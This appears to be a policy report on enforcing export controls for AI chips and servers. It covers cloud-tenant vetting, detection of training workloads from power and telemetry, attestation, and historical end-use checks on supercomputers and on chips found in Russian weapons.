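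The main advantage of approval by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is that BIS can examine how an operator checks its tenants before any chips arrive, and can withdraw the approval later. This gives a server maker information it could hardly get on its own. But the operator still approves the tenants, so BIS's approval doesn't help if a tenant rents through a convincing front company in, say, Dublin.

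The programme has barely been tested, and BIS doesn't seem to have announced that it has approved any data centre under it. BIS rewrote the programme in the Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. That rule was rescinded in November 2026, which presumably returns the programme to something like its 2024 form.

### What banks have learned

Banks have checked customers' identities for decades, under laws that punish them for failing to do so. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so benefits from a high estimate, estimated in 2023 that financial companies spend about $206 billion a year worldwide on fighting financial crime. Cloud operators would spend far less, because they have fewer customers and don't handle anything like a billion small payments a day.

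The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for American banks, surveyed 19 of them about their work in 2017. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports, which suggests roughly one follow-up per 625 alerts. The true rate is probably higher, because the banks wanted lighter regulation and an investigator may use a report years later without telling the bank.

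Nobody knows how much crime the checks deter. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized well under 1% of it.

Shell companies are one reason it is hard to identify customers. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. The owners of American shell companies are still hard to identify. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their owners, so a cloud operator that rents to a Delaware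 company can't count on the government knowing who owns it either.

Cloud operators have some advantages over banks. A money launderer can move funds through an account in a day and disappear, whereas a customer training a model has to stay for weeks. Few enough customers rent hundreds of chips that staff can speak to each one. But officials can compare reports from different banks, while cloud operators in Jakarta and Johor mostly don't have to report anything.

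### Two hundred false alarms

Even a good test will mostly flag honest tenants, because barred ones (those that the law or the operator's own rules exclude) are rare. Suppose an operator has 10,000 tenants and 10 of them are barred. Its test flags 95% of barred tenants, and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 barred tenants flagged

9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8 honest tenants flagged

The test flags about 209 tenants, of whom fewer than 10, or roughly one in 22, are barred. If the operator closes all 209 accounts, it loses about 200 honest customers. If someone spends four hours reviewing each account, the work takes 836 hours, or about five months for one person.

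If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about 13 flagged tenants, 9 of them barred. But two checks that use the same company register will both treat the same nominee shareholder as the real owner, and both will flag the same honest start-up with an offshore investor.

The operator can also test only its big customers. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 tenants rent enough chips to matter, and 8 of the barred tenants are among them. The same test then flags about 13 tenants, more than half of them barred, which is the argument for a threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed. However, the operator would not check the other two barred tenants, who may be running finished models on a server or two.

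The 95% is a guess, and no cloud operator has published its own figure. The true rate could be far lower for tenants who rent through carefully prepared companies. At 30%, the operator would catch 3 barred tenants instead of 9 or 10, but the total number of alarms would fall only from 209 to 203, so the operator would hardly notice the difference by counting alarms. To measure the true rate, it would have to send in false tenants, as Findley and his colleagues did with their emails, and see how many got an account.

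## Finding out what is being run on the hardware

Suppose the Dublin company passes every check and rents 25 servers from the Lisbon company for three months, saying it will fine-tune a translation model. The Lisbon company can test that claim without opening its customer's files, using records it already keeps for billing and for spotting broken machines.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assesses how easily a tenant could falsify each kind of record that cloud operators hold. A tenant can do almost nothing to falsify billing records, which show how many chips it has and for how long. It can distort its servers' power draw, the traffic between them, and readings from inside them, such as how busy each chip and its memory are, but doing so would probably make its own work less efficient. Operators told the researchers that they often already collect these internal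 readings to improve their services. They normally can't inspect the tenant's code, data or model settings.

A tenant that installs its own operating system also controls the readings from inside its servers.

Even the billing records set a ceiling on what a tenant can have done. If the Dublin company's H200s ran at top speed for all 7,776,000 seconds of the 90 days, they would perform:

200 chips × 989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 operations

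That is about a twenty-fifth of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The real total would be lower because chips rarely reach their top speed (Heim and colleagues assume 34% in one estimate). So the Lisbon company can be sure that nobody trained a model of that size on its 25 servers alone, but it can't tell whether the Dublin company is renting more chips elsewhere.

After the sale, a server maker usually cannot see what its hardware is running. A repair request may show that a chip overheated, but not what it was computing. If the buyer runs its own models on its own machines, no outside company has even billing records. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a partial exception, but its readings go to Nvidia and the owner, not the server maker.

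### Why training has a beat

In each step of training, all the chips process some data, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and exchange their results before the next step begins. They draw a lot of power while calculating and less while exchanging results. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the power use of a whole data centre can rise and fall about once a second for weeks.

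Network traffic also gives evidence of what is being run. *The Life of a Token* (2026) separates traffic among chips from traffic to storage and outside services. A large training run depends mainly on traffic among chips, and it may send very little to the internet even while thousands of chips continually exchange data.

Power use is less regular when a model is serving users. Requests arrive at random, the answers vary in length, and the software adds new requests to the batch as old ones finish. An operator that sees servers busy by day and quieter at night could be looking at a chatbot, an image generator or a shop's search engine.

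According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), traffic inside a single server is also unlikely to show whether a large model is being trained or used, because both require several chips.

### Three experiments

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They did 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, covering AI training, AI serving, and other work such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy.

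They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier's inner workings. The improved classifier caught every disguise it had seen before, but only 43% to 87% of new ones. Work spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, but the largest test used only eight chips.

The classifier mislabeled about 3% of the other work as training. If those errors were spread evenly, a server answering questions all day would set off about 88 false alarms across the day's 2,880 half-minute intervals. An operator should therefore judge the pattern over a day and ignore single alarms. The larger problem is that these readings come from software on the machine, so a tenant that controls the operating system can forge them.

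Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one H200. They separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, using 930 five-second recordings. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier that had never seen the disguise it was tested on still detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but at least 98% after the researchers added a rule. The method requires physical access to the machine, though, and may not work on other chips.

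One meter for a whole site would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of eight disguises was effective, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute stretches. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small tests, training an equally good model with the disguise took roughly two to four times as much computing power.

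| Experiment | Measurement | Training undisguised | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chips themselves | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% caught, or at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole site | At least 96% caught in five minutes | At least 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day |

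The site meter has not yet been tested in a real data centre. It detects a rhythm that other machinery can also produce. It suits a building with one dominant tenant, like INF Tech in its part of Indosat's data centre. The Dublin company's 25 servers draw about 0.25 MW, too little to pick out in a 100 MW building, so the operator would have to meter their racks separately.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved the problem of classifying workloads in a way that protects privacy and works even when tenants disguise what they run. The 2026 results are encouraging for identifying training on many chips. They help less with the November 2026 rule, which exempts recommender systems, because none of the three experiments tested whether a recommender can be distinguished from a chatbot. An operator therefore still depends largely on what the tenant says.

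*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that the line between training and serving may stop being a reliable boundary for rules. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of the training run generating answers for a program to grade, and it also generates answers when serving users.

### What a chip can prove

Physical measurements can suggest the type of work. To learn which software is running, an outsider can use attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. It extends the signed replies used to check location, and works like this:

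1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte.
2. The verifier, who may be the operator, a regulator or a customer, sends a new random number.
3. The chip puts the number and the fingerprints into a report and signs it with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
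4. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.

If everything matches, the verifier has evidence that a genuine machine started with the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list and trust in the manufacturer.

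*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the report from an Nvidia chip identifies the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and driver. A chip reading hospital scans and a chip running Kimi K2 could therefore return the same report, and both could match the approved list.

Proving which model is running takes a further check. The server's main processor can attest to what software is running in a sealed virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. If that software fingerprints the model's files and loads only approved ones, a verifier who has read its code can tell which model is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using trusted hardware this way to check a model's compliance without exposing the model or the test data.

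Anyone can download an open-weight model and compute its fingerprint, so a verifier could easily add Kimi K2 Thinking to an approved list. A list of banned models would be much less useful, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters and gives the model a fingerprint that nobody has on file. An attestation also covers only the machine that produced it, so a tenant can prove what one server is running without revealing that they have another.

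The same hardware can hide a workload's contents from the operator. In confidential computing, the chips encrypt their memory and the links between them with keys that the operator never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this protects the model's parameters, the users' prompts and the answers. The operator can still count the chips and hours used, and measure power and traffic.

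*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that this kind of privacy slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one by almost nothing. A tenant can therefore use the technology to prove what it is running, or to hide it, with little loss of speed. An operator that wants the proof has to demand it in the contract and may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

The seal is also imperfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security technologies of Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in most servers. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, who wrote the paper, expect that determined attackers could break the current versions.

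### What operators might report

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that operators should help governments enforce AI rules by keeping records, checking customers' claims and cutting off those who break the rules. An operator would first identify which of its hardware setups are large enough to train a frontier model. It would then ask the customers using them to declare their work, compare each declaration with readings from the chips, and question any customer whose declaration didn't match. It could report to the government only cases where it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

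They considered record keeping highly feasible with existing tools, and thought operators could probably recognise large training and serving jobs and estimate the computing power used. Without reading a customer's code or data, however, an operator couldn't confirm which training data the customer had used or which safety tests it had run, unless the customer agreed to prove it.

A customer can also split its work among operators. Heim and colleagues argued that a high threshold discourages this, because a customer trying to stay below it would need more than ten operators to train a next-generation model. The argument is weaker for the November rule, whose threshold is far lower. Three operators could each rent 757 H200s to a Chinese company, 2,271 in all, without reaching it. The split would hamper training but not running a finished model.

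Someone therefore has to add up how much computing power each customer uses. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing an operator's billing and allocation logs to find how much it supplies to each customer, and reporting to BIS twice a year. Of all the proposals, this looks the most useful for the effort involved, because the data already exist and don't reveal what a customer computes. The audits would still miss a customer that rents under several names.

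Baker and colleagues studied the harder problem of how rival governments could verify an agreement on large-scale AI. Three of the six approaches they describe rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These need little new technology, and they consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement. A whistleblower might have been enough at the Malaysian data centre that suggested a front company, since its staff knew things that were not in any register.

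The other three approaches use security features in the chips, devices that tap the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect a determined government to get around all three unless researchers make substantial progress. Many of the parts don't exist yet, including taps that both sides trust and small secured clusters for re-running samples of the declared work. If the chips' own security proved inadequate, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

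Work on some of the missing parts has begun, including the simulated power meter. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre with around 100,000 chips. Others would still have to find hidden communication devices and check the recorded work by re-running it.

### What the customers would give up

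An honest tenant has good reasons to object to some of this. A drug company's choice of training data may be a trade secret, and a hospital's prompts contain patients' records. The operator may also be a competitor, since several large cloud companies develop their own models.

| Monitoring | What it can show | What the customer gives up | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | The most computing a tenant can have done | Its spending and growth | Operators already keep them |
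| Site power meter | A large training run | Very little | Simulated |
| Probe on a power cable | Training, serving or other work | Possibly details of its model | Tested on one chip |
| Traffic patterns | Chips working together, perhaps the model | Possibly the subjects of its prompts | Operators already collect some |
| Attestation | Approved software, perhaps the model | What it agrees to prove | Available for firmware, early for models |
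| Reading code and data | Nearly everything | Trade secrets and personal data | Contracts normally forbid it |

Measurements that are not meant to capture content can still reveal it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders recovered the design and parameters of neural networks from the physical signals of the hardware. Their own probe took ten million readings a second, but their classifier did almost as well with 256 times fewer. An auditor could therefore use a much coarser probe and learn less that it doesn't need to know.

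Reading prompts would catch misuse that measuring power use cannot, but Heim and colleagues rule out giving operators direct access to customers' code and data. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses a compromise in which software opens particular logs only when a highly precise test detects signs of a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen. This would suit companies that host models for customers better than companies that rent out bare servers, because the latter don't have such logs. According to the paper, a misuser also probably wouldn't need enough computing power to stand out to a cloud operator.

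It seems reasonable for resellers to collect billing totals and coarse power readings on most tenants who rent hundreds of chips. If a classifier flags a tenant, the reseller should call them, but classifiers raise too many false alarms for a flag to justify opening the tenant's files.

### One rented server

Suppose the Dublin company rents one eight-chip server, downloads an open-weight model and uses it for a month. The server can hold a model with a trillion parameters, as the memory arithmetic showed.

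The Lisbon company may notice a transfer of about 600 GB on the first day, perhaps from a website that hosts models. Kimi K2 Thinking is about that size, but so are many other models and a modest video archive. Readings from the chips may suggest that the tenant is serving a model, but they don't identify the model or show what anyone asks it.

If the tenant's users connect over the internet, someone watching the encrypted traffic could learn more. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used only the size, direction and timing of data packets to identify which of ten open models was answering, with 97.7% accuracy. They also identified which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent with 77% accuracy, so this kind of monitoring could compromise the customer's privacy.

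That observer had sample traffic from all ten models and could separate one conversation from the next. The classifier would misidentify any model outside those ten. If the tenant's AI agents work on files stored on the server, there may be hardly any traffic to watch.

Anyone who can question the model has a better method. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the distribution of a model's one-token answers (a token is a word or part of one) with that of a known model. Across 165 models, the test's rates of accepting a wrong model and rejecting the right one were equal at 7.3%. About a hundred questions were enough to keep the error below 11%. The test could be an inexpensive way to check a public chatbot, but it doesn't work on a private server that answers only its owner.

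The server maker knows only that it once sold the machine to a company in Lisbon. The model's developer published the files and cannot see who runs them. A court could order the Lisbon company to copy what is on the server, but with confidential computing the copy would be encrypted.

Most proposals deliberately exclude small-scale use. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of chips running for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that identity checks work much better for a few large customers running long training jobs than for many small automated requests. It also relays an argument that capable open-weight models make control through cloud companies partly obsolete. Some of that control does seem to remain, because a popular service still needs an operator willing to house its servers. Even whistleblower programmes may fail for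 a single server, because one person can run it alone.

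## How end-use checks worked for earlier dual-use goods

In the 1980s, American officials could find out what a foreign customer ran on an exported supercomputer because they could make that a condition of the sale. Cray Research, the American company that led the field, sold very few machines outside the West, and its engineers had to maintain each one anyway.

### One supercomputer in Delhi

India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but the machines could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. After a year of deadlock, the two governments tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986 for one $15 million machine, though India had wanted at least two. They signed the deal in October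 1987, along with guidelines for later computer sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

Officials already cared about who used supercomputers as well as where the machines were. *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), a State Department record of a meeting about machines inside the United States, mentions an international arrangement that barred access for citizens of countries under the Western embargo, mainly the Soviet bloc.

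The US export regulations later set out the conditions that officials could attach to a supercomputer licence:

- The exporter stationed representatives at the site, or kept them readily available.
- The buyer's security staff, guided by those representatives, supervised the computer round the clock.
- The security staff decided who was an acceptable user, and could inspect a program or stop one that was running.
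- They read the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year.
- The buyer couldn't change the users or purposes named on the licence without permission.

Together these conditions covered the location, the user and the workload. The buyer employed most of the checkers, but the exporter's representatives were close enough to notice if the checks stopped.

Some evidence suggests that the access limits worked in India. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reports that Cray pointed to Indian press articles complaining of "American highhandedness" because Indian aeronautical engineers had been unable to use the weather service's Cray. The Indian press, unlike Cray, had no interest in saying that the safeguards worked. The episode shows that the safeguards stopped people who asked openly, but not whether anyone at the weather service ran other work and labeled it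 as forecasting.

Supervision was also easy to add because a Cray needed so much support. Clark's *Cray Customer Service*, an engineer's memoir, describes planned maintenance, on-site repair, spare parts kept at the site, and the special generator that every installation outside the United States needed. A customer who moved the computer to a secret laboratory would have lost the engineers who kept it running.

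The safeguards caused delays, though, which gave India a reason to build its own machines. Within about a decade an Indian government centre had developed more than 30 supercomputers and exported some to Russia, Germany and Canada, according to DQ Week's *The Supercomputer Commodity*.

### When supercomputers became ordinary

This supervision applied only to machines that officials classified as supercomputers. In the mid-1990s an American interagency group voted against selling a computer to a secret Israeli military site because, as a Cray official told the Risk Report for *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, it "was going into a black hole". The government then stopped classifying computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as supercomputers. The Israeli machine no longer needed a security plan, so the sale could go ahead even though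 American staff still couldn't enter the site.

The change was part of a wider loosening. According to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), the executive branch raised the licensing thresholds in January 1996 and sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included some countries that might pose a security or weapons risk. According to the report, exporters could now send many computers to tier 3 countries without a licence, but had to record the end user, every company in between, and the end use.

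Congress tightened the rules in late 1997 with a defence law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, and required the department to check each computer after it arrived. Exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales, most of which went ahead without a licence. They shipped 390 computers in fiscal 1998, and the department completed checks on 104 of them, or 27%, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*.

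The Commerce Department rated all 104 favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the export. If the 104 had been a random sample, that would be good evidence. Had 3% of the computers been missing, the chance of finding all 104 in place would have been only:

0.97^104 = 0.042

But the sample wasn't random. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers had gone to China, according to GAO's *Export Controls*. The department hadn't visited any of the computers exported to China before the two governments agreed on end-use visits in June 1998, when most of the fiscal year had passed. It had thought asking to visit them would be futile.

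The perfect score on 104 checks also excluded one in which officials had discovered that two computers might have gone to a military user, because they hadn't completed it. The law set no deadline for completing checks, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

Even a completed visit mostly confirmed where the computer was. An official who saw it in a university basement couldn't tell what it had calculated the week before, and nobody read its logs every day.

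By then the controls covered computers sold in ordinary shops. In 1999 Apple ran a television advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer, because it was fast enough to fall under the export rules. The government kept raising the threshold to keep up with mass-produced processors, and by 2002 the threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 figure. Stationing an engineer beside each machine made sense for a few Crays, but not for computers that a small company could order by post.

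### Chips in Russian missiles

The chips that Russia puts into its missiles and drones are even harder to track. Many cost a few dollars or less, and their makers sell large numbers through distributors. In February 2022 the United States tightly restricted exports of such goods to Russia. Like a server maker, a chipmaker that sells through distributors must follow up on red flags.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (September 2024) described how the American chipmakers Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and Analog Devices handled this duty. Their combined exports to Kazakhstan were over 550 times greater in 2023 than in 2021, and their exports to Armenia were nearly 12 times greater. The subcommittee's staff saw few explanations other than the war.

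Texas Instruments and Intel didn't routinely audit their distributors' export controls. AMD and Analog Devices did, but they didn't audit every distributor each year. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, since an AMD audit official called such audits "not difficult" and "scripted". In July 2023, someone sent Texas Instruments photographs of boxes from a customer of its largest distributor, which were said to be destined for Russia. The company blocked that customer but didn't audit the distributor.

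Texas Instruments also sold chips directly on its website, where buyers ticked a box to confirm that they weren't military users. When BIS asked who was behind one suspicious buyer's purchases, the company could offer only the ticked box.

In Ukraine, the independent group Conflict Armament Research also traces chips found in captured or downed weapons. It reads the markings on the chips and asks each maker where it sold them. The four companies responded very differently.

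| Chipmaker | Trace requests since the 2022 invasion | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Answered in about three to four months, naming the distributor and intended end user where it could |
| Intel | At least 31 | Answered in 1 to 14 months, usually six or more |
| Texas Instruments | Over 100 | Had sent no findings by July 2024 |
| Analog Devices | 20 | Hadn't engaged by March 2024 |

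AMD's answers show that a chipmaker can trace at least some of its products. But a reply that takes four months gives a front company plenty of time to close. Gigabyte traced its rack from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer in a weekend, but it was tracing one expensive machine while reporters waited for an answer.

Comparing records worked better than tracing one chip at a time. In early 2024 BIS gave all four companies customs data and asked them to check it against their distribution records. Each found customers that might be supplying Russia and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran its own report with commercial risk software and found 11 more. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, had published an analysis of similar data in June 2023. Several banks contacted the institute about it, but no chipmaker did.

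After reviewing its own compliance, Analog Devices stopped selling to brokers and resellers and through other companies' websites. Its new team for policing unofficial sales blocked $66 million of orders in fiscal 2023. The company gave up some revenue but stopped using the sellers it could monitor least well.

These efforts haven't kept American chips out of Russian weapons. In August 2026, Ukraine reported 5,816 foreign parts in 202 Russian weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. In September, Livingstone (2026) reported in *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* that Russia still used dozens of American and European components in its ballistic missiles. AMD had answered trace requests best, but its chips were among the parts that Ukrainian intelligence identified in one of these missiles,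 the Iskander-1000, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*.

A total like 5,816 is weak evidence of whether the controls have improved, because some of the parts may have reached Russia years ago. The date on a chip is better evidence. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) describes a Geran-4 drone, shot down over the Kyiv region, that contained American chips dated March 2026. If that is right, the chips went from the factory to the battlefield in about eight months, more than four years after the restrictions began.

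In the first ten months of 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion worth of the goods its weapons makers most need, in more than 800,000 transactions, which is too many to check individually. Each weapon also needs very few of these goods, so a suitcase of smuggled chips can supply many missiles. Controls that stop nine such suitcases in ten may still not stop missile production.

### What 1,840 checks a year can find

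Government end-use checks cover all these goods, from chips to machine tools, but BIS checks very few shipments. A specialist searches shipping records for a suspicious shipment, and BIS notifies the company or its government. An officer then visits and recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the goods are where they should be and are being used properly. "Unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had disappeared.

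The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment. The 2024 total was more than 1,440, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). BIS officers stationed at American embassies and consulates did about 88% of the 2025 checks. If there were still 11 of these officers, as in 2024, each averaged nearly three checks a week in addition to doing paperwork.

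Elsewhere, BIS sends two agents from the United States, who usually make 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the second report (December 2024) in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' series *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*. At five or six visits a day, including travel, the agents have time to confirm that a company exists and perhaps to see the goods. They couldn't check a large fleet of AI servers at that pace, because even a small random sample takes more than a working day.

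The same Senate staff found that about a quarter of checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) gives separate figures for the two ratings, based on 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favourable. It rated 38 (about 6%) unfavourable, meaning officers found signs of a violation, and 94 (about 14%) unverified, meaning they couldn't reach a conclusion.

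The State Department runs a similar programme, called Blue Lantern, for arms exports. It closed more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025 and rated 27% of them unfavourable, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The share was more than a third the year before, according to the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

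Blue Lantern's 27% and BIS's 6% are not directly comparable because the two programmes use "unfavourable" differently. The most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern rating was a refusal to cooperate (55 cases), which BIS would usually call unverified. Blue Lantern's share is about the same as BIS's unfavourable and unverified checks combined, which make up about a quarter of its total. Neither programme's figures estimate how much of all trade is diverted, because officials pick the most suspicious shipments to check.

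The auditor found weaknesses both before and after the visits. The specialists searched millions of records by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked back 12 months and another up to five years. After a visit, BIS was supposed to put any company it couldn't verify on a watch list within days. It never added 15 of the 94, and it took more than a year to add another 23. Licensing officers who checked the list in the meantime would not have found these companies on it.

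Coverage is even thinner for China and Hong Kong. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on 9.35 million exports between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about one for every 14,600 shipments, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS had objected to a similar comparison in the earlier audit because most American exports are things like farm goods that it doesn't control. The objection is fair, and a better figure would count only sensitive shipments.

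But the objection doesn't explain why officers never carried out 23 of the 642 checks, or why BIS learned of this only from the auditors. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million, roughly the price of six or seven AI servers. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations on China and is working on them.

### Where AI servers fit

An AI server falls somewhere between a Cray and a missile chip.

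| | Cray for India, 1987 | Chips in Russian weapons | Eight-chip AI server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15 million | Often a few dollars or less | About $270,000 to $350,000 |
| Number | A handful outside the West | Billions a year | Hundreds of thousands |
| Size | Needs its own machine room | Fits on a fingertip | About 130 kg, moves on a pallet |
| Support from the maker | Constant | None | Useful, but an owner can manage without |
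| Resale | Almost none | Brokers and websites | Dealers who will pay well |
| Remote use | Approved users only | Doesn't apply | Anyone with an account, from anywhere |

AI servers sell for enough to pay for proper tracing. A chipmaker can reasonably say that it can't follow every two-dollar part, but that excuse doesn't work for a server that costs as much as a house and has its own serial number. It is also reasonable to expect an answer to a trace request within days. There are also fewer distributors, so auditing each one yearly, which AMD's auditor thought easy for ordinary chips, should be easier for AI servers.

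There are too many AI servers to bring back the Cray system for each one. The world has roughly four million H100 chips, enough to fill 500,000 eight-chip servers, and BIS makes fewer than 2,000 checks a year on goods of all kinds. But many AI servers are housed together in large data centres, and one person can supervise a building. If a resident auditor costs $200,000 a year, that is about 0.2% of the price of the racks in Jakarta and 1.4% of the Lisbon company's $14 million order, but more than half the price of a single server.

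The Cray conditions seem worth reviving for large sites, especially the daily reading of usage logs by someone who doesn't depend on the buyer. Licences for H200s already require the Chinese recipient to check who uses the chips remotely. The 1980s approach would add a representative of the exporter at the site and an agreed list of users and purposes. Cloud operators already keep account records, which makes this easier. But checking is also harder because a cloud operator may have thousands of tenants, each with its own secrets, while the weather service had one purpose.

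Support gives sellers of AI hardware less influence over buyers than it gave Cray. An owner can run an air-cooled server for years with spare parts from a dealer. A liquid-cooled rack with 72 chips is more like a Cray because few technicians know how to repair one, but a buyer in Shanghai with enough money can hire them.

Leaked chips also matter less for training AI models than for building missiles. Training needs a large cluster, so controls that stop most of a smuggler's shipments can still hold it back. The few shipments that get through may be enough to run a finished model, as they may be to build missiles.

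The 1990s also showed that as hardware improves, smaller systems reach a fixed performance threshold. The threshold in the November 2026 rule now equals a little over four racks of Blackwell chips. When chips are about four times as fast, a single 72-chip rack will reach it. BIS will then have to either license deals that look small by that time, or raise the threshold and stop checking clusters it now considers significant.

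## What sellers stand to gain or lose by checking

Most of the checks that sellers skipped were cheap. Phoning a landlord costs nothing, and a flight to Porto plus a day's work might cost $3,000 on an order worth $14 million. The larger cost comes if a check turns up a problem, because the seller then loses the sale. A server maker that asks nothing further keeps its customer, and can be penalized for not knowing more only if BIS can show that it had reason to ask.

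### The profit on one order

Supermicro kept about 11% of its revenue as gross profit (what is left after paying for the goods) in fiscal 2025. At 10%, a server maker would earn $1.4 million on the Lisbon company's 40 servers. Nvidia would earn about $6.7 million on the same order if it sold the 320 chips for $30,000 each and kept 70% as gross profit.

Turning down an order costs a seller less when chips are scarce, since another customer will take the same servers a few weeks later. Scarcity may help explain why Nvidia was able to be strict in 2026. According to Reuters' *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*, more than half of its previous customers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan failed a tougher first review, and Nvidia took them off its list until they made changes. But a salesperson whose commission depends on this quarter's orders may not want to wait for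 the next buyer.

The diverter has far more to gain than the seller. TNW (2026) reports that servers with Nvidia's B300 chips sell in China for around $1 million each, nearly double the US price.

### Fines, and what companies have paid

For each violation of the EAR, BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For the Lisbon order, the maximum is $28 million. A criminal conviction carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for a person. BIS can also bar a company from receiving American goods, which can do more harm than any fine. After BIS did this to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in April 2018, ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. It then agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow to have the ban lifted.

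Other large settlements show how much the price of a violation varies:

| Company | Goods and buyer | Value of the sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools for a military university | About $45 million | Over $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | About $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

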